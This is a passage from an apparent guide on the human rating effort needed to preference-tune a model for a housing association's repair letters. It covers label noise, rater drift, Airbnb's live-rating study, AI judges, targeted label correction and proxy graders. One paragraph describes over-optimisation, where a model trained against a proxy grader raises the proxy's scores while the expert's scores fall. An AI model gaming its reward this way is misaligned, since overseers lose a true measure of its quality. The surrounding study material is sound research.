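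| Labels flipped | Agreement between two raters | Multiplier | Ratings equal to 500 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 1.2 | 617 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 | 781 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 | 1,389 |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 | 3,125 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 | 12,500 |

HealthBench's 77.5% agreement would give a multiplier of 1.8 if all the disagreement were random. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most real ratings have a flip rate of 5% to 20%. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, however many there are.

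A proof about preference training gives the same multiplier. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjusted the DPO loss to allow for wrong labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss as labelled − e × loss with the labels swapped] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this subtracts the effect of the flipped pairs. They proved that the remaining error in the model's weights is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where d is the number of adjustable weights and n is the number of comparisons. The information lost to wrong labels can't be recovered, so keeping that limit the same as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. The proof covers a simplified model and assumes that the flip rate e is known, so the multiplier is only a rough guide for planning.

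Experiments suggest that an organisation with plenty of data can tolerate many wrong labels. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), researchers flipped some of the preference labels before training a model with DPO to write plans for everyday tasks. Its win rate against a larger model, PaLM 2-L, was 83.0% with 10% of the labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. With SFT alone, the win rate was 47.7%.

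By the formula, going from 10% to 30% flipped labels is like throwing away three-quarters of the data, or halving it twice. Performance fell by 3.5 percentage points, less than two points for each halving, because losing data makes little difference on the flat part of the curve. An organisation with 300 ratings is probably on the steep part, where the same noise would lower performance more.

### One rating each, or three?

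With a fixed number of ratings, the association could have one person rate each draft, or have three people rate each draft and take the majority verdict, which would give it only a third as many examples. If each rater is independently wrong a fraction e = 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 10.4% of the time.

The table converts 3,000 ratings into the equivalent number of perfectly rated drafts, using the same formula.

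| Each rater's mistakes | 3,000 drafts rated once | 1,000 drafts rated three times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,920 | 891 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 627 |
| 30% | 480 | 323 |

Rating new drafts is better in every case than rating the same drafts again, and it also adds variety, which the formula doesn't count. Using a third rater only when the first two disagree is better than always using three. If raters make mistakes 20% of the time, this takes an average of 2.32 ratings per draft, so 3,000 ratings are worth about 811 perfect ones, still fewer than the 1,080 from rating 3,000 drafts once each. The first rating also adds little work, because someone has to read each draft before sending it, while a second rating is extra work.

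Rating a response more than once makes sense where a single wrong rating does more damage, as in the held-out test set or among the rare thumbs-down ratings, which training weights 12 times as heavily as thumbs-up ratings. It also helps when there are few drafts of a particular kind, such as the handful about broken lifts.

Scoring every item accurately takes far more raters. Conde and colleagues usually want 10 to 20 people per word, and they test whether that is enough by measuring reliability, which is roughly how closely one group's average scores would match those of another group of the same size. To raise reliability from r to a target t, the number of raters must grow by a factor of t(1 − r)/[r(1 − t)]. If 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6 and the target is 0.8, the factor is 2.67, which means 32 raters. (Conde and colleagues get 19 for the same example, apparently because of an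 arithmetic error.) The association doesn't need such accurate scores for training, because errors on individual drafts partly cancel out across the whole set.

### Disagreement that more ratings won't settle

The formula assumes that mistakes are random. Suppose instead that half the repairs team rejects any letter that says "our complaints team can consider compensation", because it raises the subject of money, and the other half approves it as helpful. Another thousand ratings would measure this split more precisely, but the model would still be learning two conflicting standards. A mistake that every rater makes is worse, because there is no disagreement to reveal it. If nobody checks deadlines late on a Friday, collecting more ratings then will reinforce the model's tendency to give wrong deadlines.

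Real disputes usually mix both kinds. When Liu, Lian and colleagues reviewed the cases where their two readers differed, they attributed 48.7% to human error and 39.4% to ambiguity in the reports. One way to separate the two is to have the same people rate the same drafts again some weeks later. Someone who reverses their own verdicts is making random errors, whereas two people who repeat their verdicts but contradict each other hold different views.

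Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this test for physicians because HealthBench has no repeat ratings. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast samples repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Replacing the strictest or most lenient raters may do little to reduce disagreement. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual raters changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

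Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was unclear or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Still, if showing raters the policy passage and the repairs record cut disagreement from 28.0% to 13.2%, and the disagreement were random, the multiplier would fall from 2.3 to 1.4. The association would then need about 40% fewer ratings for the same result.

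Software can help find suspect labels, but it can't decide whose view is right. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a training method that estimates whether each comparison is correct, reversed or really a tie, and uses it accordingly in training. With 5% to 30% of labels deliberately swapped, it did better than the other methods tested on a model with 1.5 billion weights. But artificial swaps are random. If a colleague consistently applies a minority view of the compensation rule, such a method could treat their labels as mistakes.

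A manager has to settle such disputes. Until then, keeping the disputed drafts out of training is safer, as Savage and colleagues did with patients' messages. They graded 2,400 messages and used 1,800, leaving out those that were ambiguous or needed no reply. Once the repairs manager has ruled on the compensation sentence, someone must re-rate the old drafts that the ruling affects, or the model will keep learning both answers.

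## Why does it take weeks or months of staff time?

Training the model takes very little of that time. Suppose the association trains on 500 letters, with about 1,000 tokens per example, counting the instructions, the policy passage, the tenant's message and the reply. Two passes through the set come to a million tokens. Training a LoRA add-on takes roughly four arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip launched in 2020, can do perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second on this kind of work, so it would finish in about five minutes.

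Staff work takes up the rest of the time. *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?* (hamel.dev, 2025) reports that 60% to 80% of development time on its writers' own projects went to studying errors and evaluating outputs. The writers teach a course on evaluation, so they may spend more time on it than most, and their figure covers AI products in general, whether or not the model was tuned.

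### Finding out what the standard is

The association could write down its deadlines and its rule about money in an afternoon, because it already has policies on both. But policies don't cover everything that makes a letter good or bad, and staff may not think of a requirement until they see a letter that breaks it.

Suppose a draft tells a tenant to top up the boiler's pressure before the engineer comes. No rule mentions this, and a member of staff approves the draft as helpful. A fortnight later the model drafts the same advice for an 84-year-old tenant, and the team decides that letters shouldn't ask tenants to touch the boiler. If the earlier approval stays in the training set, the model will learn to give advice that the association no longer wants.

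Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to judge outputs, but they discover many of those criteria only while judging. The researchers watched nine people who built language-model products for a living. The participants spent up to 40 minutes marking a model's outputs as good or bad and writing criteria for checking them. The model had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets.

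Five of the nine participants added criteria when they met an unexpected kind of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent, without believing it was bad.

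Relaxing a rule to fit what the model tends to write may be sensible if the rule was too strict. It may also mean that people have got used to a fault, which could easily happen to a repairs team that reads forty drafts a day.

That study is weak evidence about a repairs team that knows its own policies, because it followed only nine developers on a task the researchers supplied. But another study found the same pattern. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for things like job applications, essays and emergency patients. They too worked out their criteria gradually as they read the scored items, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

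Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would produce a final standard, because the criteria change with what the model produces. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on a course that Shankar helps teach, is more optimistic. It recommends reading about 100 varied outputs before writing a detailed standard, and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of fault. At five minutes each, 100 outputs take one person a little over a working day. The two views are compatible if the organisation settles its standard for one version of the model and revises it for the next.

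Early ratings take less time to correct if staff recorded a reason with each one, because the team can then search for the drafts that a new rule affects and re-rate only those. If staff recorded only a thumbs up or thumbs down, someone has to reread every draft.

### Training raters and settling disputes

Raters can interpret the same written standard differently, so they need practice. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a small study with groups of five raters, describes a two-hour training session, 100 practice examples with feedback, and regular sessions afterwards to keep ratings consistent between raters. If six people in the repairs team each spend four hours on the initial training and practice, the association will have used 24 hours of staff time before it collects any ratings for the training set.

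Disputes come up throughout the project. The hamel.dev guide recommends that people rate the same examples separately, find the part of the standard that caused each disagreement, and add a definition or example that settles it. They then re-rate every item the change affects. If they still disagree, one expert decides and records the reason. For small and medium-sized companies, the guide recommends having that expert set the standard from the start, which avoids most of the meetings. The risk is that the model learns that person's blind spots.

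### Waiting for cases

Staff can't rate letters that nobody has needed yet. For any type of request,

weeks of waiting = examples needed / (messages per week × share of messages of that type)

Suppose the association receives 200 repairs messages a week and 1% are about broken lifts. Collecting 30 lift examples takes 30 / (200 × 0.01) = 15 weeks, however many people are available to rate them. Some problems are also seasonal, so a team that starts in May will see few heating failures until the autumn.

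The formula applies only if staff rate every draft. If they rated only 5%, a slightly higher share than NVIDIA's employees rated, the association would collect ten ratings a week and need almost two years to reach 1,000.

Searching old records can shorten the wait. hamel.dev suggests looking for signs that tend to accompany a rare failure, such as repeated attempts or an unusually long exchange. The association could search last year's messages for "lift", have the model draft replies to the matches, and rate those drafts in one sitting.

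### How Airbnb went from months to weeks

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of rating responses as part of ordinary work. It describes a system at Airbnb that searches company documents and suggests replies to customer support agents. Originally, annotators worked separately from live support, judging material from past and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool, and each update of the models took three months.

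The new arrangement put the rating into the agents' own work. For each case, an agent saw two suggested replies and took four steps:

1. Choose the better reply and say how much better it was.
2. Record whether they would use it, and why.
3. Score the relevance of the documents behind it.
4. Name any information that was missing.

Forty agents each rated about 11 cases a day, on a message channel where customers expected an answer within hours. They rated more than 5,000 cases in all. At 440 a day, that is 11 to 12 working days of collection, and updates now took weeks.

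Zhao and colleagues judged the quality of the agents' ratings by checking them against what the agents did. For example, an agent who marks a policy as irrelevant and then relies on it in the reply has contradicted their own rating. "Agreement" here therefore means consistency between an agent's ratings and actions, rather than agreement between two raters.

| Judgement | Agreement, separate annotation | Agreement, live rating |
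|---|---|---|
| Which reply is better | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Whether to use it | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Whether the documents are relevant | 43.6% | 92.3% |

The rise for documents is large, but some of it may come from how it was measured, since people who have just answered a customer will tend to rate the documents in line with their answer. The rise for preferences is less certain, because in a separate experiment with the same tool on about 2,000 cases, agreement on the better reply was only about 67%.

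That experiment compared rating during a case with rating after it. The delay made almost no difference to the first three steps, but agreement on missing information fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. The association's staff could therefore note a missing policy during the case and leave the other judgements until they are less busy.

| Measure | Before | Tuned on separate annotation | Tuned on live ratings |
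|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |

Training on live ratings raised helpfulness by 8.4% and correctness by 3.6% over the original system. Agents preferred the tuned system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the original's in 33%, and the rate at which they used its suggestions rose by 4.5%. But the old method had already achieved 60% of the gain in helpfulness and 55% of the gain in correctness. The test cases also came from the live ratings, which favours the model trained on them, so speed is a stronger argument for the new arrangement than these gains.

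The extra steps had some value. Training on the replies that agents clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only the preferred replies that agents had also chosen to use, both scores rose above their original levels, to 0.718 and 0.137. Small models gained most from the ratings. A Llama model with 8 billion weights improved in helpfulness from 0.379 to 0.606, while one with 70 billion improved from 0.632 to 0.644.

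An automatic filter discarded much of the agents' work before training. It used a language model to find inconsistent ratings and replies that ignored their instructions, and it removed 14.3% of the examples before the team trained the search models and 34.5% before it trained the model that writes replies. The filter improved search and citations but made no statistically significant difference to helpfulness or correctness. At the higher rate, an organisation that wants 500 usable examples has to collect about 764.

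### What the ratings cost in hours

Zhao and colleagues also timed each step, and their figures allow a rough estimate of the total. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme times.

| Step | Median minutes | Trimmed mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better reply | 1.30 | 2.17 | 4.02 |
| Decide whether to use it, and why | 0.95 | 2.07 | 3.71 |
| Score the documents | 1.87 | 3.33 | 4.65 |
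| Name missing information | 1.63 | 2.43 | 3.41 |
| Sum for one case | 5.75 | 10.00 | 15.78 |
| Hours for 5,000 cases | about 480 | about 830 | about 1,300 |

The estimates differ so much because a minority of ratings took very long. At every step, at least three-quarters of the ratings took less time than the mean. Multiplying the mean by the number of cases gives the total recorded time. Medians don't add up this way, so their sum, 5.75 minutes, is only a rough guide to how long a typical case takes. The typical case probably takes longer, because a case can be quick at three steps and very slow at the fourth.

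The recorded time may overstate the work involved, because the clock may have kept running if an agent left the form open while dealing with another customer. Zhao and colleagues recommend the median as the best indicator of effort.

The agents' productivity also points towards the lower end. Eleven cases a day take 63 minutes by the medians and almost three hours by the means. The agents reportedly remained about as productive as colleagues who weren't rating, which is hard to believe if they were losing almost three hours a day. Even 63 minutes is around an eighth of a working day.

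### Raters who tire or change their minds

Zhao and colleagues warn that rating alongside live work could increase agents' workload and tire them over time. They suggest rotating the task, adjusting the workload, giving agents breaks from rating, and providing training and incentives. Their study was too short to show whether quality would fall.

Agreement between labellers can fall over a longer project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. They first practised on 65 tweets in two rounds, with a discussion in between, then worked through seven batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

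Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, even though the tweets hadn't become harder, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. Speed wasn't a useful warning sign, since the students took about as long over tweets they disagreed on as over those they agreed on.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. The students also finished the early batches promptly, so the effects of timing and fatigue are hard to separate. The delays arose because the students had to fit rating around their main work, as a repairs team would during a cold January. Agreement fell most sharply around assignment deadlines and tests, and the last batch took a month towards the end of the semester.

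Raters contradict themselves even when they are fresh. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The earlier label-noise calculation gives the same figure for raters who are wrong a fifth of the time. People were more consistent when they had originally called one response much better (74%) than slightly better (59%), so an organisation short of time could leave the slight preferences out of training.

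These reversals can also look like progress. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, they used the first ratings to adjust the system that selected the ideas. The ideas selected by the adjusted system scored 0.29 points higher out of 10. But each researcher also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and the score for that idea rose by 0.44 points. There was no improvement once the scores were corrected for that shift.

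The rise in the unchanged idea's score could itself have been due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that raters become more lenient, but it does show how easily a small gain can disappear. It is reassuring that researchers' views of how much qualities such as clarity and originality matter stayed much the same, although the questionnaire fixed the list of qualities and left little room for new criteria. The association could copy the method by including the same ten old drafts in every round of rating, since a change in their approval rate would mean that the team's standard had changed.

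### Rating again after the model changes

A tuned model makes different mistakes from its predecessor. It may stop offering £50 and start promising a three-day repair for gutters, and ratings of the old drafts won't reveal that. hamel.dev advises a new review after any significant change to the model or its instructions. It reports from experience that the typical cycle is two to four weeks, with a target of at least 100 fresh outputs each time.

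Old ratings keep some of their value. Airbnb's team got better results from training on a mixture of old and new ratings than on new ones alone. The mixture raised the precision of document search by 8% on old cases and 4% on recent ones.

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, show how rounds of criticism work when many people share the load. The three Microsoft researchers recruited 411 finance and business professionals to criticise AI-written answers to 520 questions about companies. The process had three stages:

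1. **Critique.** Each person compared three answers to a question, chose the best, and wrote what they liked and what they would improve.
2. **Analysis.** The researchers and a language model sorted the comments into themes, such as missing summaries and weak headings.
3. **Revision.** A language model used the themes to write a list of criteria. It also rewrote the answers in two ways, once from the written comments and once from the votes alone.

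A seven-day pilot with 107 of the professionals led the researchers to ask about content and format separately in their questionnaire. The main collection took another 14 days. A new group of 100 professionals then spent five days rating the winning answers to 50 questions against the rewritten versions, without knowing which was which.

The average score rose from 6.87 out of 10 to 7.33 for rewrites based on comments and 7.29 for those based on votes, and the difference between the two was well within chance. For 18 of the 50 questions, the original answer was still the best. Some of the weakest answers gained up to four points, while the strongest lost 2.2 on average. Part of this pattern is probably luck, because an answer that happened to get harsh ratings will seem to improve when people compare it with anything else. Still, revising every answer in a second round can make good ones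 worse.

The professionals needed two to three minutes per critique, or roughly 130 to 190 hours for all 3,853. Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert takes two to four hours to write one such answer, which would come to between 1,040 and 2,080 hours for 520 questions. They didn't compare the rewrites with expert-written answers, and they built the collection to test models and didn't train one on it. The short calendar time also depended on having many participants. Six people sharing the 3,853 critiques would each have spent about 27 hours on them. Nearly a third of the suggestions for improvement were blank or no more than five words long, even though the participants were paid.

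### A calendar for the housing association

The following calendar uses invented quantities for illustration. It assumes 200 messages a week, six raters and a repairs manager who settles disputes. Rating adds one to four minutes to the time spent on each draft, which is close to the median and mean times that Airbnb's agents took to decide whether to use a reply.

| Weeks | Work | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
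| 1–2 | The manager and a colleague each read 100 drafts, then write the first version of the standard | 24 |
| 3 | Six raters attend a two-hour session and practise on 60 drafts | 24 |
| 4–8 | Staff rate 1,000 drafts as they handle them | 17–67 |
| 9 | The team settles disputes, re-rates 200 drafts under the new rules and writes 100 careful corrections | 27–37 |
| 10 | A technician prepares the data and trains the model; staff rate 200 test replies | 33–43 |
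| 11–13 | Staff rate 600 drafts from the tuned model | 10–40 |
| 14 | The team settles new disputes, retrains and tests again | 30–40 |
| Total | | 165–275 |

The two training runs take perhaps ten minutes of these 14 weeks. Rating new drafts as they arrive takes eight of the weeks but at most two-fifths of the hours, because the team is mostly waiting for tenants to write. Six people share forty drafts a day, so each spends 7 to 27 minutes a day rating. Hiring more raters wouldn't shorten weeks 4 to 8. At this rate, Airbnb's 5,000 cases would take this association 25 weeks.

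The calendar doesn't cover rare cases, since 1,600 drafts would include only about 16 on lifts. It also allows only for a short check of the tuned model, and a proper acceptance test before staff rely on the model could add more time.

### Who pays for the hours

Ling and colleagues paid each participant $15 for 20 to 30 minutes, so the cost of their ratings is visible. When an employer adds rating to an existing job, it still takes paid time, but that expense appears in no budget. Airbnb's agents spent about an hour a day on rating while reportedly keeping up with their coworkers. Zhao and colleagues give no figures showing where that hour came from, and the agents may have had spare time or worked harder.

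If a repairs team has no spare time, tenants wait longer for replies or staff rush the ratings. Someone then has to find and correct the rushed ratings. A manager can avoid this by reducing raters' caseloads during the rating weeks and scheduling the work outside the coldest part of the winter.

The staff time spent on tuning should also be in proportion to the time it saves. If better drafts save staff two minutes of editing on each of 200 messages a week, the association saves about 6.7 hours a week and recovers its 165 to 275 hours in 25 to 41 weeks. If the supplier retires the base model before then, the association keeps its corrected letters but has to repeat the training and checking.

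## Can the same result be had with fewer human ratings?

Fewer human ratings can be enough to some extent, because a second model can do much of the routine rating. In experiments since 2025, researchers matched the results of full labelling with between 6% and a third of the labels. But their labels came from public datasets or a stronger model rather than an organisation's staff, and they still needed thousands of labels.

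### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model, such as the one that Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons of summaries, gives a whole response a single score. It learns through the same Bradley–Terry formula that underlies DPO:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score A − score B)

Suppose the reward model gives the letter with the Friday deadline a score of 2.0 and the £50 draft a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.82, so the model predicts that staff would choose the letter 82% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.2 if they choose the letter and −ln 0.18 = 1.7 if they choose the £50 draft, and training changes the two scores much more in the second case.

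After training, the reward model can score any number of new replies. An organisation can use the scores to label pairs for DPO. It can also use them for reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes several replies to each message and training makes those with above-average scores more probable.

An AI judge is a general model that receives two drafts and a description of a good draft, then picks the better one. It needs no training on the organisation's ratings. *PRBench* (2025) tested AI judges on legal and financial answers, for which experts had written detailed criteria. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 against 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.54.

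### Where a general judge goes wrong

Without such criteria, a judge can apply only general standards of quality, and the £50 draft is rather good by those standards. The judge will therefore make most of its mistakes where the house standard differs from ordinary practice. Suppose it agrees with the repairs manager on 92% of letters that don't involve money and 55% of those that do. If a tenth of letters involve money, overall agreement is 88%, which sounds acceptable, but the judge is barely better than a coin toss on the rule about compensation. In *RLTHF*, a Microsoft study, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) similarly note that the examples that are hard for a judge are often the most important ones for a specialised task.

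Adding the unusual rule to the judge's instructions helps only if the judge applies it. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed a criterion for each of 1,000 medical conversations, so that answers that had met it should now fail and the rest should pass. The judge gave the same verdict as before for 67.8% of one model's answers and 83.2% of another's.

This judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. It also missed most reversals when the researchers changed the answer and kept the criterion, so it was weak in general. A current model would probably do much better. The association could run the same check on its own judge by reversing the rule about money and counting how many verdicts change.

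### Correcting only the doubtful labels

Xu and colleagues let a general model label everything, then used human effort only where its labels looked wrong. Their method, RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), has six steps:

1. A general model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the criteria and marks the better response in every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels.
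3. Software subtracts the reward model's score for the response marked worse from its score for the one marked better. A high margin means that the label fits the pattern of the others. A low or negative margin makes it doubtful.
4. People correct a batch of the doubtful labels. Where the margin is strongly negative, the software can simply reverse the label.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each normally repeated four times, and on the AI labels with higher margins. They leave out the remaining doubtful ones.
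6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then use the final reward model to label the whole dataset for DPO.

They tested the method on two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations (HH-RLHF) and one of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The win rates in the table show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the tuned model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Measure | Conversations | Summaries |
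|---|---|---|
| Human labels used, as a share of the dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Agreement with human preferences, GPT-4o alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Agreement after targeted corrections | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, the same number of random corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

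The human corrections were essential. In another experiment, which started from a weaker labeller, GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method with human labels raised agreement on the conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Five rounds of retraining without human labels raised it to only 75.7%. On the summaries, agreement rose from 74.7% to 83.7% with human labels and to 75.2% without them.

How the researchers used the corrections mattered as much as having them. Without repeating the corrections or leaving out doubtful AI labels, they reached only 75.8% agreement on the conversations and 76.0% on the summaries. A few thousand corrections have little effect among tens of thousands of AI labels, many of them wrong.

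The datasets are also large, with 161,000 pairs for conversations and 93,000 for summaries, so 6% and 7% are about 9,700 and 6,500 human labels. At the 1.3 minutes that Airbnb's agents typically took to choose the better reply, that is roughly 210 and 140 hours of work. The results don't show that 6% would be enough for a much smaller dataset, such as 60 labels for 1,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues ran the rounds on a quarter of each dataset and warn that an eighth may contain too little variety. An eighth of the conversation dataset is still 20,000 pairs, about twice the number of messages the association receives in a year.

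These experiments used the existing labels in the two datasets as the human ratings. Those labels record general preferences about chatbot answers and summaries, whereas an organisation's staff would apply a house standard. Xu and colleagues had also cleaned the labels by training a reward model on all the original ones and reversing those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. This probably made the labels easier for another reward model to predict, so the method may work less well on ratings from a real repairs team.

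The method has another weakness for an unusual house standard, because it can find a wrong label only if that label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the other labels. If GPT-4o consistently preferred letters offering £50, the reward model would learn the same preference, those pairs would have high margins, and nobody would check them. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues ask people to check a few of the most confident labels at the start, fewer than one pair in a thousand. The association should check more, and make sure to include confident labels on letters about money.

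Microsoft has used this idea in a product. Chandra (2025), in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*, says Microsoft's approach lets a customer's experts clean an entire dataset while labelling less than 10% of it. This is the vendor's own claim, and Chandra gives no customer results to support it. At launch, the product was open only to organisations with more than 5,000 Copilot users.

### Written feedback and a grader that keeps up

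Written comments carry more information than clicks, so they might further reduce the number of ratings needed. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. In place of a human expert, a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 or 4.5) critiqued each sampled output in detail and scored it out of 100.

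Most of the training used a cheaper grader, called a proxy, built from the same small model that was doing the writing. Training against a proxy works for a while and then leads to over-optimisation, in which the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's scores fall. Ye and Benton therefore worked in a loop:

1. Train the writing model to earn high scores from the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores on a small sample begin to fall.
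3. Collect new critiques from the expert on what the model now writes.
4. Update the proxy with those critiques and resume training.

The researchers updated the proxy either by adding grading instructions or examples based on the critiques to its prompt, or by fine-tuning it on the critiques. Because the fine-tuned proxies were more robust, the researchers updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

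For comparison, they also trained each writing model directly on the expert's scores for up to about 100,000 outputs. This raised the stories' scores by 39 points and the research plans' by 18. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved with fewer scores.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
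| Proxy updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Updating the proxy's prompt used very few samples but achieved only about a third of the gain, and for research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy alone. Improving the writing model's instructions did worse still. Fine-tuning the proxy achieved all or most of the gain but needed more critiques. The smallest successful versions began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each later round. If staff took two to three minutes to write each critique, like the finance professionals in Ling and colleagues' study, the first 3,000 would take 100 to 150 hours. Starting with far fewer might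 backfire, since fine-tuning on a small number of critiques at first made the story proxy agree less with the expert.

A proxy trained only to predict the expert's scores did much worse. It led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps in every round, even with as many samples as the version that used the most. A proxy trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. For the association, this is a good reason to have staff write a sentence or two about why the £50 draft is wrong. The evidence is indirect, however, because Claude Opus writes long, thorough critiques, and a repairs team busy in January won't have time to write comments like that.

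### Choosing which drafts to rate

Active selection means choosing the examples that should teach the model most and asking people to rate only those. Ye and Benton tried it when updating the proxy's prompt, which had room for only five to ten critiques. They chose outputs on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method worked better than picking at random.

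Xu and colleagues did gain from targeting, but they already had a label for every pair, and many of those labels were wrong. Checking a label improves the dataset mainly when the label is wrong, so it helps to target likely mistakes. Ye and Benton were instead choosing new material for a grader to learn from, and a critique of an ordinary story can be as useful as a critique of a puzzling one. It is also unclear how much of Xu and colleagues' gain came from targeting. Their comparison apparently added random corrections without repeating them or removing the doubtful AI labels, and those two steps made a very large difference.

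Other recent results are mixed too. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, repeatedly trained models with DPO on pairs of their own fresh responses. They compared random pairs with an active method that picked the prompts the model was least sure about, then the response pairs with the largest predicted difference. The active method had no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per cycle. But in some tests of one fragile model, Gemma-2B, random selection lowered general ability by about 10 points on average, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The models had at most 7 billion weights, and AI judges provided the labels.

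By contrast, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from choosing pairs of responses with a big predicted gap in quality. Models tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs did better than models tuned on 60,000 random ones. Older methods, which select for uncertainty or for the best responses, did worse than random selection, partly because they often paired two strong answers.

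The source of the responses may explain the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the outputs of 30 different models, so the gaps could be very wide. Oh and colleagues chose from several attempts by one model, which is what the association would have. The association would probably find its widest gaps in its corrections, which pair a draft that breaks a rule with a letter that follows the rule.

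For reward models, the savings were smaller. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match a reward model trained on the full set. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection method for reward models with a mathematical guarantee on how many labels it needs. But an organisation can't tell from this guarantee whether random selection would have done nearly as well on its own letters.

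A small organisation can therefore start with a random sample, then add more examples of rare but important cases, such as broken lifts and requests for compensation.

### Examples that nobody has to rate

A model can also write training examples. NVIDIA's team, for instance, turned four errors into about 5,000 examples. Melikidze and colleagues used no human ratings at all. For every prompt, they paired a response from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and treated the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on four general tests from 0.506 to 0.643, slightly more than any method that used ratings.

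If such a crude rule does so well on those tests, doing well on them is weak evidence that a model has learned one organisation's standard. A larger model has no more information about the association's policy on compensation than a small one, so it might still offer the £50, but in better prose.

The association could instead use its own rules to build pairs of good and bad responses. A model could add an unauthorised offer of payment to an approved letter, with the original as the good response and the altered letter as the bad one. Staff would only have to check a sample. The additions would have to read naturally, though, or the tuned model may learn to avoid awkward sentences and still make unauthorised offers.

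### Training against a rubric

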